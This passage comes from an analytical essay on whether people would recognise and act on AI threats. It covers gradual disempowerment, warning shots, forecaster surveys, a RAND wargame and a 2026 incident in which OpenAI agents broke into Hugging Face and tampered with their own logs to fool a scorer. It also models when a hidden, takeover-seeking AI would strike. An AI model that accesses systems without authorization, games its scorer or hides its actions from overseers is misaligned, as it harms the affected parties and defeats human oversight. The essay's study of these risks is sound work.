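The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI does all the work, the income goes to whoever owns the companies and machines, and by default those owners are people. They could have AIs invest for them, and as the main customers they would still shape what companies and artists produce. The leaders of a few powerful governments and AI companies could also ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and agree to prevent it. Davidson finds it much more plausible that a small elite would end up with power. If developers can reliably make AIs do what people want, he guesses that everyone losing influence is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused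 by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied below the post that legal rights can outlast real power. English kings once had a large say in setting customs duties and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer has much say in the matter. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. The objection is a good one on whether people notice, because these kings knew they had opponents. But those opponents were people who wanted the king's power, and gradual disempowerment doesn't require any such people.

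Davidson's argument is also less comforting for people outside the elite. Most people would still lose their influence without an attack, and those best placed to stop this would have the least reason to, although the public would at least have someone to blame.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička expects people who lose out to AI to fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that the scenarios of Kulveit and Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, as though society would just look on. The Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than weavers were. They also don't need proof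 that AI caused a layoff, because Jedlička thinks it matters more whether the public believes it did.

Jedlička admits that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and that AI could erode human influence for a long time before unrest broke out. Kulveit and colleagues would add that strikes and uprisings work because employers and governments need people, which AI could change. Resistance would therefore be most effective early on, when people have lost least. People are also more likely to resist when AI takes their jobs than when it makes decisions about them, because a dismissed caseworker knows what happened and when, while a claimant who gets a refusal can't tell whether a person would have decided differently.

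The hope that AI would warn people depends on whether they want to hear the warning. Davidson considers a case in which people prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the danger, and companies stop offering honest AIs because these make the companies look bad. Davidson finds this more convincing than expected but still unlikely, partly because AIs will have to be truthful wherever users can check, and that honesty may carry over to other subjects. Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) describes a related habit among AI safety researchers, who often leave the problem for future AIs to solve.

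*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on what users like. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments or take over their personal decisions. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why. Users gave the moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average.

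Developers train chatbots partly on what people like, so those ratings are a problem for anyone counting on AI to tell people uncomfortable truths. But the severe cases were rare, and the problems were concentrated in personal matters such as relationships, so the study can't show whether companies or ministries are losing control. Some users also noticed what had happened to them: they regretted sending messages that Claude had written and felt that the words were not their own.

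The public already seems to worry about something like this. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 62% of Americans saw a high risk that AI's growth would lead people to lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The figure was 68% among Democrats, 63% among independents and 55% among Republicans. Only 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction.

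This is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, in which nobody sees anything until it is too late, but not evidence that people see the whole problem. The question was about people's ability to decide for themselves, and someone could answer yes while thinking of students who can't write an essay and have no view on who controls the economy or the state.

The poll also shows why seeing a danger may not be enough. While 57% said AI was bad for society, 50% said it was good for them personally. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* describes a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026 in which both worry about AI and use of it for research had risen over the past year. People can have good reasons for each of their choices and still dislike the combined result. The ministry's officials could be in the same position, and they couldn't tell from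 a warning about the overall trend which of the seven handovers to refuse.

### Whether this is a contest

The word "contest" is misleading here because it suggests an opponent whom people could deter, bargain with or beat, and no such opponent is easy to find. Critch describes the production web in two ways and thinks both are accurate. One is that many companies and machines each played a part and none was mainly responsible. The other is that competitive pressure gradually pushed people out. In neither description did anybody set out to defeat humanity.

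But the process can still be hard to stop. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, that person soon catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Similarly, if one company stops automating, its customers go to another. Critch notes that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to change its plans than to keep one person from going along. For AI, that would mean rules that bind all the competitors at once. Pollution is hard to control because it requires the same kind of rules.

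A conflict could still break out among people. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and wealth depend on AI, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost theirs. Everyone would recognize that conflict, and the radicals might win. But if they took over the ministry and kept the system, they could check its decisions no better than the people they replaced.

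## The case that people would recognize the threat and act

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett argues that many stories about AI catastrophe falsely assume "an inattentive humanity." In these stories, an AI does something alarming, news coverage ends within days, and governments do nothing.

Barnett's main example is a story by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn. In it, someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, another AI tries to start a cult that will free it from its data center, and a medical AI hacks a computing cluster and asks strangers to join an experiment. People forget all of this as quickly as they would an oil spill. Stefan Schubert commented that this was implausible. He argued that people understand oil spills and don't expect many more after one happens, but that harm from a poorly understood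 technology that grows more powerful every year would make them worry about what came next.

Barnett thinks the events of 2023 strengthened Schubert's point. That year leading AI scientists signed a statement about the risk of extinction, Congress held a hearing on AI risk, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety, and President Biden signed an executive order on the subject. AI had done little harm by then. Barnett attributes the attention more to the sudden improvement of language models than to any campaign.

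AI has arrived as a series of widely used products, and Barnett expects its abilities to keep growing noticeably over years, which would give researchers time to demonstrate and study failures. Barnett also expects people to plan ahead, listen to experts fairly often, and care about not being killed. People would be more likely to overlook the threat in the scenario some writers once had in mind. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky described a small team that builds an AI in a basement, after which the AI improves itself too quickly for anyone outside to react.

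Barnett estimated a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible rules before 2035 for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to question a model after altering its internal settings, for example, or have a second model check its answers for lies. Barnett doesn't claim that such tests would catch every deceptive AI, but expects regulators to tighten the rules if deception proves hard to detect. Barnett worries more about hasty, badly designed laws. A 1998 American copyright law, for instance, banned people from bypassing copy protection even when they weren't infringing anyone's copyright, and some critics say this discouraged security research.

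The events of 2023 are good evidence that people can become concerned about AI before it does much damage. They are weaker evidence that the concern lasts, since Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. Barnett's forecast could also come true without protecting anyone, if the government required sensible tests and a deceptive AI passed them. Barnett also predicts regulation, which falls well short of mobilization and won't be enough if AI is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

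### The least patient AI

Barnett's argument depends on AIs failing visibly. Pessimists answer that a dangerous AI would wait until it was nearly certain to win. But if there are many such AIs, one of them acting too early may be enough to alert people.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a takeover needs ten years of secret preparation. Each AI has to guess how long it needs, and the guesses average ten years with a standard deviation of two. If each AI strikes when its guessed time is up, the AI with the lowest guess strikes first.

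| Number of AIs guessing independently | Average time of the first strike |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3 years |
| 10 | 6.9 years |
| 100 | 5.0 years |
| 1,000 | 3.5 years |

If a hundred AIs were preparing to attack, the first to strike would be about half prepared. Its attack would probably fail, and people would then know to look for the other ninety-nine.

The argument assumes that the AIs guess independently, and this assumption is weak. A million copies of one model would probably make much the same mistake, so their guesses might count as only one. If a few companies supply most of the world's AI, the top row is the realistic one, and an attack that comes less than two years early might still succeed. An AI that knew its guess was unreliable could also wait longer to be safe. So the argument is strongest if there are many different AIs, some of them badly made.

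### A danger to the people in charge

Chernobyl and the attacks of September 11, 2001 may be poor guides to how governments would respond to AI, though people who doubt that governments will act without a disaster often cite them. Most politicians could wait until after those disasters to act, because their own lives didn't clearly depend on preventing them. A misaligned AI could kill politicians along with everyone else, and there might be no smaller disaster first. Leaders who understood this would have a selfish reason to take the threat as seriously as a possible war with a rival power.

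Concern could also grow without any disaster. Job losses might turn voters against AI, and harmless incidents or public statements by experts might get the attention of people who had not been following the subject. People often get very upset about problems much smaller than an AI threat.

This is a good argument that leaders would act if they understood the danger, but a weaker one that they would come to understand it. In the worked example with invented numbers, it raises the chance that people act together in time much more than the chance that enough powerful people agree the threat is serious. Leaders also stand to gain more than most people from AI's economic and military benefits, which gives them a reason to doubt the warnings.

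The atomic bomb is the best precedent for leaders understanding such a danger in advance. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Roosevelt set up a committee, which at first provided $6,000 for research. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. Their estimate was far too low, but it persuaded the British government to investigate. By the end of 1941 Roosevelt had approved a much larger American program, which went on to employ more than 100,000 people and tested the first bomb in July 1945.

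The American atomic bomb project shows that a government can mobilize in response to an argument, years before anyone has seen the danger. But Roosevelt's government acted because Germany might build the bomb first, and its response was to try to build one faster. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about international control before the bomb was ready, to avoid an arms race, but they rejected the idea.

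After Hiroshima, hardly anyone doubted that the bomb was dangerous. In January 1946, the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly set up a commission to propose, among other things, how to eliminate atomic weapons. That June, Bernard Baruch presented the American plan. An international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first and work out the controls afterward.

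Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. In December the commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan failed without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. By the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads. Whether either government would have kept its side of a bargain is debatable, but both saw that nuclear weapons were dangerous.

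Countries could find it easier to agree on AI than on nuclear weapons in one respect, because a misaligned AI would not serve even the country that owns it. A government convinced that its own AI was misaligned would therefore have reason to stop developing it even if its rivals continued. But a government that only half believed this would see a powerful, risky weapon and might race to build it, so a warning that only partly convinces governments could be worse than no warning.

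Governments may also be harder to convince. Frisch and Peierls could calculate how much energy a bomb would release, and physicists elsewhere could check their reasoning, but nobody can yet calculate whether a future AI will turn on people.

### Do people have to feel it?

People often know about a danger for years and do nothing until something makes it feel real. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a personal example. The writer was young, felt fine and ignored the risks of an unhealthy habit. Then a routine blood test showed high fat levels, and the writer changed the habit almost immediately, despite learning little new.

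Cyberattacks show a similar pattern, according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*. In 2015 attackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They did no physical damage, but the company shut the pipeline, drivers lined up for gasoline, and the White House got involved. The Colonial attack was technically simpler but got more attention because it disrupted more people's daily lives.

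The nuclear case fits too. Governments had known about the danger since 1945, but it was in the year after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and, with Britain, agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground.

This is the best objection to the idea that leaders will act out of self-interest, since people neglect their own health all the time. But it doesn't follow that many people have to die before leaders act. The blood test was only a number on a page, and the missile crisis ended without a nuclear explosion. Even fiction can make a danger feel real to a leader before it has happened. In 1983 President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles, though nobody can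 say how much the film had to do with it.

### How convincing does a warning shot have to be?

Optimists and pessimists also disagree about what a warning shot has to achieve. AI safety researchers were already arguing about this in 2020. Some said a warning shot must change the minds of more than half the people who dismiss the risk of extinction, and concluded that there probably wouldn't be one. Others replied that hardly any event could do that for any existential risk, but they expected plenty of frightening failures that would persuade most people there was a serious problem.

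Other sources use different thresholds for a warning shot. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on the Alignment Forum, requires more than half of policymakers to want to stop AI development. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action against the danger of superintelligence.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as recognizing the threat and acting on it. Suppose an AI working for a bank steals $2 billion and hides the theft for a month. The public is furious, and Congress passes a strict law on AI in banking.

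| What a warning shot has to do | Does the bank theft qualify? |
|---|---|
| Show most people that there is a serious problem | Yes |
| Change the minds of more than half of those who dismiss extinction risk | Probably not, because theft is a long way from taking over the world |
| Make more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development | No, they want safer AI in banks |
| Lead to effective action against superintelligence | No, the law covers only banks |

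Two people could agree on every detail of this story and still disagree about whether it contained a warning shot. The two sides in 2020 found much the same thing. The side with the higher bar for a warning shot accepted that most of the dispute was about where to set that bar, and that a series of smaller incidents could do as much as a single large one. For example, if each incident persuaded a tenth of the remaining skeptics, seven incidents would persuade more than half of the original skeptics. That assumes nobody changes back and the last skeptics are as easy to persuade as the first, which is optimistic.

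No single bar suits every purpose. The second bar is too high for regulation, because new safety rules can pass while many skeptics remain unconvinced. It may be too low for a worldwide halt, which a few determined governments could wreck. The fourth bar requires a successful response, so it would exclude an incident that everyone understood but nobody acted on, even though it led people to recognize the threat.

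### What forecasters thought two disasters would do

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people on both sides of the debate over AI risk how future events would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. Eleven "concerned" participants, all experts in relevant fields, and eleven "skeptics", mostly forecasters with excellent records, spent eight weeks discussing whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly converged. The final median was 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptics.

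One question was about "escalating warning shots" by 2030, meaning two disasters caused by AI, the second within three years of the first. The first would have to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days, and the second would have to kill at least 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage. The table gives participants' median answers after they were asked to spend about an hour on the question.

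| | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both disasters happen by 2030 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Chance of existential catastrophe if they do | 17% | 1.3% |
| Chance of existential catastrophe if they don't | 23% | 0.1% |

Surprisingly, the median participant in the concerned group would be *less* worried after two AI disasters, which makes sense if the disasters would frighten governments into acting. But when the same group had spent about ten minutes on a nearly identical question, its median chance of catastrophe rose to 37% if the disasters happened. Disasters would be evidence both that AI is dangerous and that people are about to respond, and participants disagreed about which mattered more. In the longer exercise, one participant in the group gave a 90% chance of catastrophe after the disasters and another gave 6%. With only eleven people in the group, we can learn little from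 the median about which of them was right.

The skeptics' estimate would rise thirteenfold but still be close to 1%. A skeptic could be convinced of the danger and still reasonably give a low number, because the forecasts include whatever skeptics expect people to do about it, and they might expect a fierce response to the disasters. A skeptic with a low forecast could also support action. One saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die, so a campaigner might win that person's vote without changing the forecast.

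The definition also includes warning shots that kill nobody. The NotPetya malware of 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion in damage worldwide, and many people have never heard of it. An AI could cause two disasters on that scale without making the public feel much more threatened.

The question most likely to bring the two sides closer was whether the testing organization METR, or a similar group, would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Such a finding, which would come from laboratory tests rather than a disaster, would raise the median skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But most of the expected convergence came from the concerned group, who would worry less if years passed without such a finding.

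Rosenberg and colleagues also found that people were most willing to follow their own side. The skeptics would learn the most from top forecasters becoming worried, while the median skeptic's estimate wouldn't move if well-known AI safety researchers became much less worried. Recognition of the threat may therefore have to spread separately through each group that people trust.

The project also produced some unplanned evidence for Barnett's view. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates during those eight weeks, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously. One went from 60% to 30%. Yet concerned participants often predicted that new policies wouldn't change their estimates much. People who worry about AI may underestimate how much a political response would reassure them, although it could reassure them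 without making them safer.

### Managing without a shared alarm

Another optimistic view is that society can deal with AI without recognizing a single threat. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but are nothing like a separate species. They intend the comparison as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat AI.

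People could deal with the dangers of AI one at a time, as they did with electricity. In the 1890s, faulty wiring was causing fires in American cities. Insurers paid for a laboratory to test electrical equipment and worked with engineers to write a national wiring code. Nobody had to see electricity as an enemy or mobilize the country against it. Similarly, banks could deal with AI fraud, hospitals with AI errors and software companies with AI hacking, and each would need to recognize only its own problem.

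This approach needs time, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect there to be enough because technology spreads slowly. Narayanan's slides on the essay distinguish several stages: researchers invent a method such as the language model, companies turn it into a product such as a code editor, early users write simple apps with it, and eventually people change how they work. There is a big gap between a model and a useful product, and institutions can adapt in the meantime.

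The essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, therefore recommends resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. People can also mobilize against a threat that doesn't exist, and the essay warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

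*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain why a comforting view spreads, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong. A better objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor predict only the *median* outcome, the middle of the range they consider possible, and don't give probabilities for the rest. Someone could accept their median prediction and still think there was a 5% chance of losing control of AI for good. The wiring code came from experience with many fires, each of which left most people alive to learn from it, but resilience doesn't help against a disaster that nobody recovers from.

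The view could also make a real warning easier to dismiss. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor find it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 seemed to make people more sympathetic to their thesis. They argue that a single product shouldn't change anyone's view of where AI is heading. That is sensible advice about products, but someone who applied it to an AI that had escaped its developers' control might wait for a second escape before taking the threat seriously.

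Ordinary institutions also have trouble with harms that none of them has the job of catching. A court could overturn a benefit wrongly refused by the imaginary ministry that handed its work to AI, and an auditor could catch a mistake in the ministry's accounts. But neither would be responsible for checking how many decisions people still made.

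## Whether an attack could be traced to an AI

An attack that kills people in a single day is easier to notice than a slow loss of influence, but people can still be wrong about who launched it. In 2025 the American research organization RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which the players don't know at first who launched an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, each with different players.

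The players took the roles of the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and had two hours to recommend a response. In the first half, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and the government can't identify the attacker. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, launched the attack and that nobody controls them. By then the agents have spread through networks around the world and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

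### Responses that exclude one another

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would keep China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had acted on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilize against China near Taiwan while also asking for its close cooperation.

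Officials deciding whether to retaliate have to consider how much damage each possible mistake would do, as well as who the most likely culprit is. Suppose, for illustration, that confronting an innocent China would do three times as much damage as cooperating with a guilty one. If *p* is the chance that China is guilty, confrontation has the lower expected damage only if *p* is greater than 3 × (1 − *p*), which means above 75%. Officials who were 60% sure of China's guilt would therefore have good reason not to retaliate, even though China was the most likely culprit. But the players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive responses, so officials who feared a second attack might settle for weaker evidence about the first.

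The players called steps that made sense whoever was responsible "no-regret" responses. The government could strengthen the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centers that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But the players doubted that the government could shut down only the riskiest systems, and they didn't know what a wider shutdown would do to the economy. The steps would give investigators more time, although many players thought that by the second half it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the AI.

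Four runs can't show how a real government would behave. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organizations, and 17 were current or former officials. Analysts made up 12 of the 14 players in the first run and none of the 11 in the last. Smith and colleagues don't count how many players favored each response, so it is unclear whether the officials chose differently from the analysts.

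A bigger limitation is that the players learned from the script that AI agents were responsible, so they didn't have to weigh conflicting evidence or persuade a doubtful president or a foreign government. The exercise is good evidence that attribution would matter, but it doesn't show whether anyone could achieve it.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and its staff used AI to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face, the reconstruction took hours instead of days, even though the first AI models it tried refused to help because the records contained real attack commands.

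The timeline below relies mainly on the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | | A team sees an agent use the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents |
| June 27 | | An alert leads staff to a hacking test, but those on call advise that there is no need to stop it |
| July 5 | | Responders find that an internal service is compromised, take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
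| July 7 | | Hacking tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into its systems | Does not know |
| July 16 | Discloses an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent and says it doesn't know which model was behind it | |
| July 17 | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data were affected |
| July 19 | | A new alert reveals strange activity in its own systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
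| July 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found, and that an OpenAI server's name appears in its evidence | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and concludes that its models were probably involved |
| July 21 | | Says publicly that its models did it |

OpenAI had known for weeks that some of its agents were misbehaving, but it didn't connect them to the intrusion at Hugging Face until July 20, a week after the intrusion ended. This was partly because the relevant information was split between people. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the agents' message board, although another team had seen agents using it in May. The company admits that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

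OpenAI's first public account was more flattering. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, that OpenAI had detected the attack and disclosed it to Hugging Face. According to the August report, OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face three days earlier as a worried customer, unaware that its own models were the intruders.

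The explanation of why the models attacked also changed. In July, OpenAI said the models had wanted the answers to the test. METR, the testing organization, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their recorded reasoning. They concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Finding this out took an extra five weeks, even with a cooperative developer.

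The RAND players had wanted a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack, but this case had elements of both. OpenAI did not intend the intrusion, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. Yet the agents worked toward the intrusion for days. One noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and the group went ahead anyway.

### If no developer had come forward

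Without OpenAI's admission, people would probably have blamed a criminal. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and said the model could have been a company's model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules, or an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run without such rules. Both explanations suggest that a person chose the model for the attack. Hugging Face was right that an AI had carried out the attack, but it had no way of knowing that nobody had ordered it.

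Hugging Face's chief science officer, Thomas Wolf, told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder had been browsing cybersecurity datasets and not looking for anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. Suppose investigators were at first 95% sure that a criminal was directing the agent, and that such behavior is ten times as likely if nobody is (both numbers are invented). They should then have raised their estimate of the chance that nobody was directing it from 5% to about 34%. That would be a reason to keep looking, but a criminal would still be the more likely explanation.

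The name of an OpenAI server was a stronger clue, and it might eventually have led the police to the company. They would still have had to rule out a hacker who had broken into OpenAI, an employee who had misused its models, and someone who had planted the name to mislead them, and they could have done that quickly only with OpenAI's records.

Luck also helped OpenAI identify the attack. In July, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* expressed doubt that the company would have identified it if Hugging Face had not found a model that would analyze it. The August timeline partly addresses that doubt, since OpenAI's own monitoring raised the July 19 alert. But that alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. If the agents had stopped on July 13, the alert might never have come.

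The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on July 23, might not have forced OpenAI to speak up either, even if it had been in force. The bill would make large developers report certain dangerous events, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The draft dates from July 13, before the public knew of the intrusion, so its writers did not design the exemption for this case, but as written it could cover an accident of this kind.

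In some future cases, the developer may be unable or unwilling to come forward. A company that releases an open-weight model doesn't see what the model does on other people's computers. A military laboratory might see everything its AI does and keep quiet. An AI that had copied itself to other machines would be outside its developer's monitoring, so there would be no transcripts like those that explained the Hugging Face intrusion.

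Even where transcripts exist, an AI may have altered them. The agents at OpenAI ran what METR and Redwood called a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions to fool the scorer. OpenAI says the agents wrote very openly about their attempts at deception in their recorded reasoning, which helped investigators detect the deception. An AI that kept such plans out of its reasoning would be harder to catch, so developers would need to store at least one set of records where their models can't change them.

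### Attacks that states did not admit

Governments have long attacked one another without declaring it, and victims have often needed months to name the attacker. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to computers around the world. It mainly destroyed data, though it looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that Britain blamed the Russian military on February 15, 2018, and the White House followed a few hours later.

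| Attack | When it became known | When the US government publicly blamed a state | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack of Sony Pictures | November 2014 | December 2014 (North Korea) | Under 4 weeks |
| WannaCry ransomware | May 2017 | December 2017 (North Korea) | 7 months |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | February 2018 (Russia) | Nearly 8 months |
| SolarWinds espionage | December 2020 | April 2021 (Russia, formally) | 4 months |

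These delays reflect more than the time it took to find the culprit. A government may know who attacked and keep quiet to protect its sources, or because it isn't ready to respond. Ukraine's security service accused Russia within days of NotPetya, and Axios noted that the White House was reluctant to criticize Russia at all.

By these standards, ten days from the intrusion at Hugging Face to a public attribution was very fast, because the party responsible investigated itself and confessed, which hostile states almost never do. Without a confession, an attack by an AI could be harder to trace than one by a state. Intelligence agencies have watched Russian and North Korean hackers for years and know their tools and habits, while a new AI model has no such history. Millions of people may also use the same model, so identifying it wouldn't reveal who was running it, or whether anyone was.

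Governments can also reject a finding about who carried out an attack. Russia denied responsibility for NotPetya, and in *US accuses Russia of NotPetya ransomware attack*, the Russian state news agency TASS used the word "claimed" to report the White House's accusation. The United States and its allies could still respond together, because they didn't need Russia to agree. If an AI were spreading through the world's networks, however, they might need the cooperation of governments that didn't believe them.

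### The disputed origin of COVID-19

Attribution can also remain in dispute for years, even when the stakes are enormous and many capable people are working on it. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 within weeks of the first reported cases. Almost seven years later, governments still disagree about whether the virus reached people from an animal or through a laboratory accident in Wuhan.

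An expert group convened by the World Health Organization published its latest assessment of the origin of COVID-19 on June 27, 2025. Its 27 members concluded that the available evidence favored an animal origin, either directly from bats or through another species. But WHO (2025) kept all hypotheses open because China had not shared information WHO had requested, including hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories.

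American intelligence agencies are split on the origin of COVID-19. According to a January 2025 memo, which the government released in June 2026 after a lawsuit, the CIA had joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in considering a research-related accident more likely. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates such assessments, favored a natural origin. *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, by U.S. Right to Know, the group that sued, reports that the memo called both explanations plausible. The CIA and the Department of Energy had low confidence in their judgments, and the FBI had moderate confidence, according to Hart in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter that strongly favors the laboratory explanation.

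Also in June 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, released more documents under the headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Anthony Fauci, who led the US institute for infectious diseases during the pandemic, has called accusations of a cover-up preposterous and thinks the evidence leans toward a natural origin. The headline presented the cause as settled, but the agencies Gabbard oversaw had still not reached a definitive conclusion, according to Çebi Demir (2026), in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress*.

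By November 2026, people were arguing about the investigators as much as about the virus. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, asked for an inquiry into whether Fauci and others had secretly helped write an influential 2020 paper that argued for a natural origin. One of the paper's authors denied it. *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion column, said that no scientific evidence for a laboratory leak had ever emerged. That is a stronger claim than WHO's experts or the intelligence agencies have made.

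Two features of this dispute could recur with AI. First, a party that might be to blame holds the best evidence, as would happen if an AI company or a military laboratory held the logs. Second, the answer would embarrass somebody powerful, so people have reasons to prefer one conclusion before they see any evidence.

Doctors could treat patients and companies could develop vaccines without knowing where the virus came from. The dispute over its origin mattered for assigning blame and preventing the next pandemic, but much less for dealing with the current one. The RAND players, however, couldn't choose between confronting China and cooperating with it until they knew who was responsible.

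### Proving it and being believed

Technical attribution means collecting enough evidence to convince competent investigators. Their finding gains public acceptance when enough people, including those with power, believe it. An attack by an AI raises several technical questions, and people could doubt the answer to any of them.

| Question | Evidence that would settle it for investigators | What a doubter could still say |
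|---|---|---|
| Did an AI carry out the attack? | Thousands of actions, at a speed and in a pattern that people could not manage | Criminals use AI too |
| Whose AI was it? | A match between the victim's records and those of a developer or cloud company | Someone planted the match or broke into the company |
| Did a person order it? | The AI's instructions, its recorded reasoning, and logs of who had access to it | The company chose which records to hand over |

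Hugging Face worked out on its own that the attacker was an AI. On July 20, Hugging Face and OpenAI compared their findings and established whose AI it was. It took longest to establish whether a person had ordered the attack, and outsiders can only partly check the answer. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its findings and gave METR and Redwood a large set of transcripts. But it asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, and Forlini noted that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. Nothing suggests that OpenAI hid an order to attack, which would have made little sense, but a suspicious government would still want to see the prompt.

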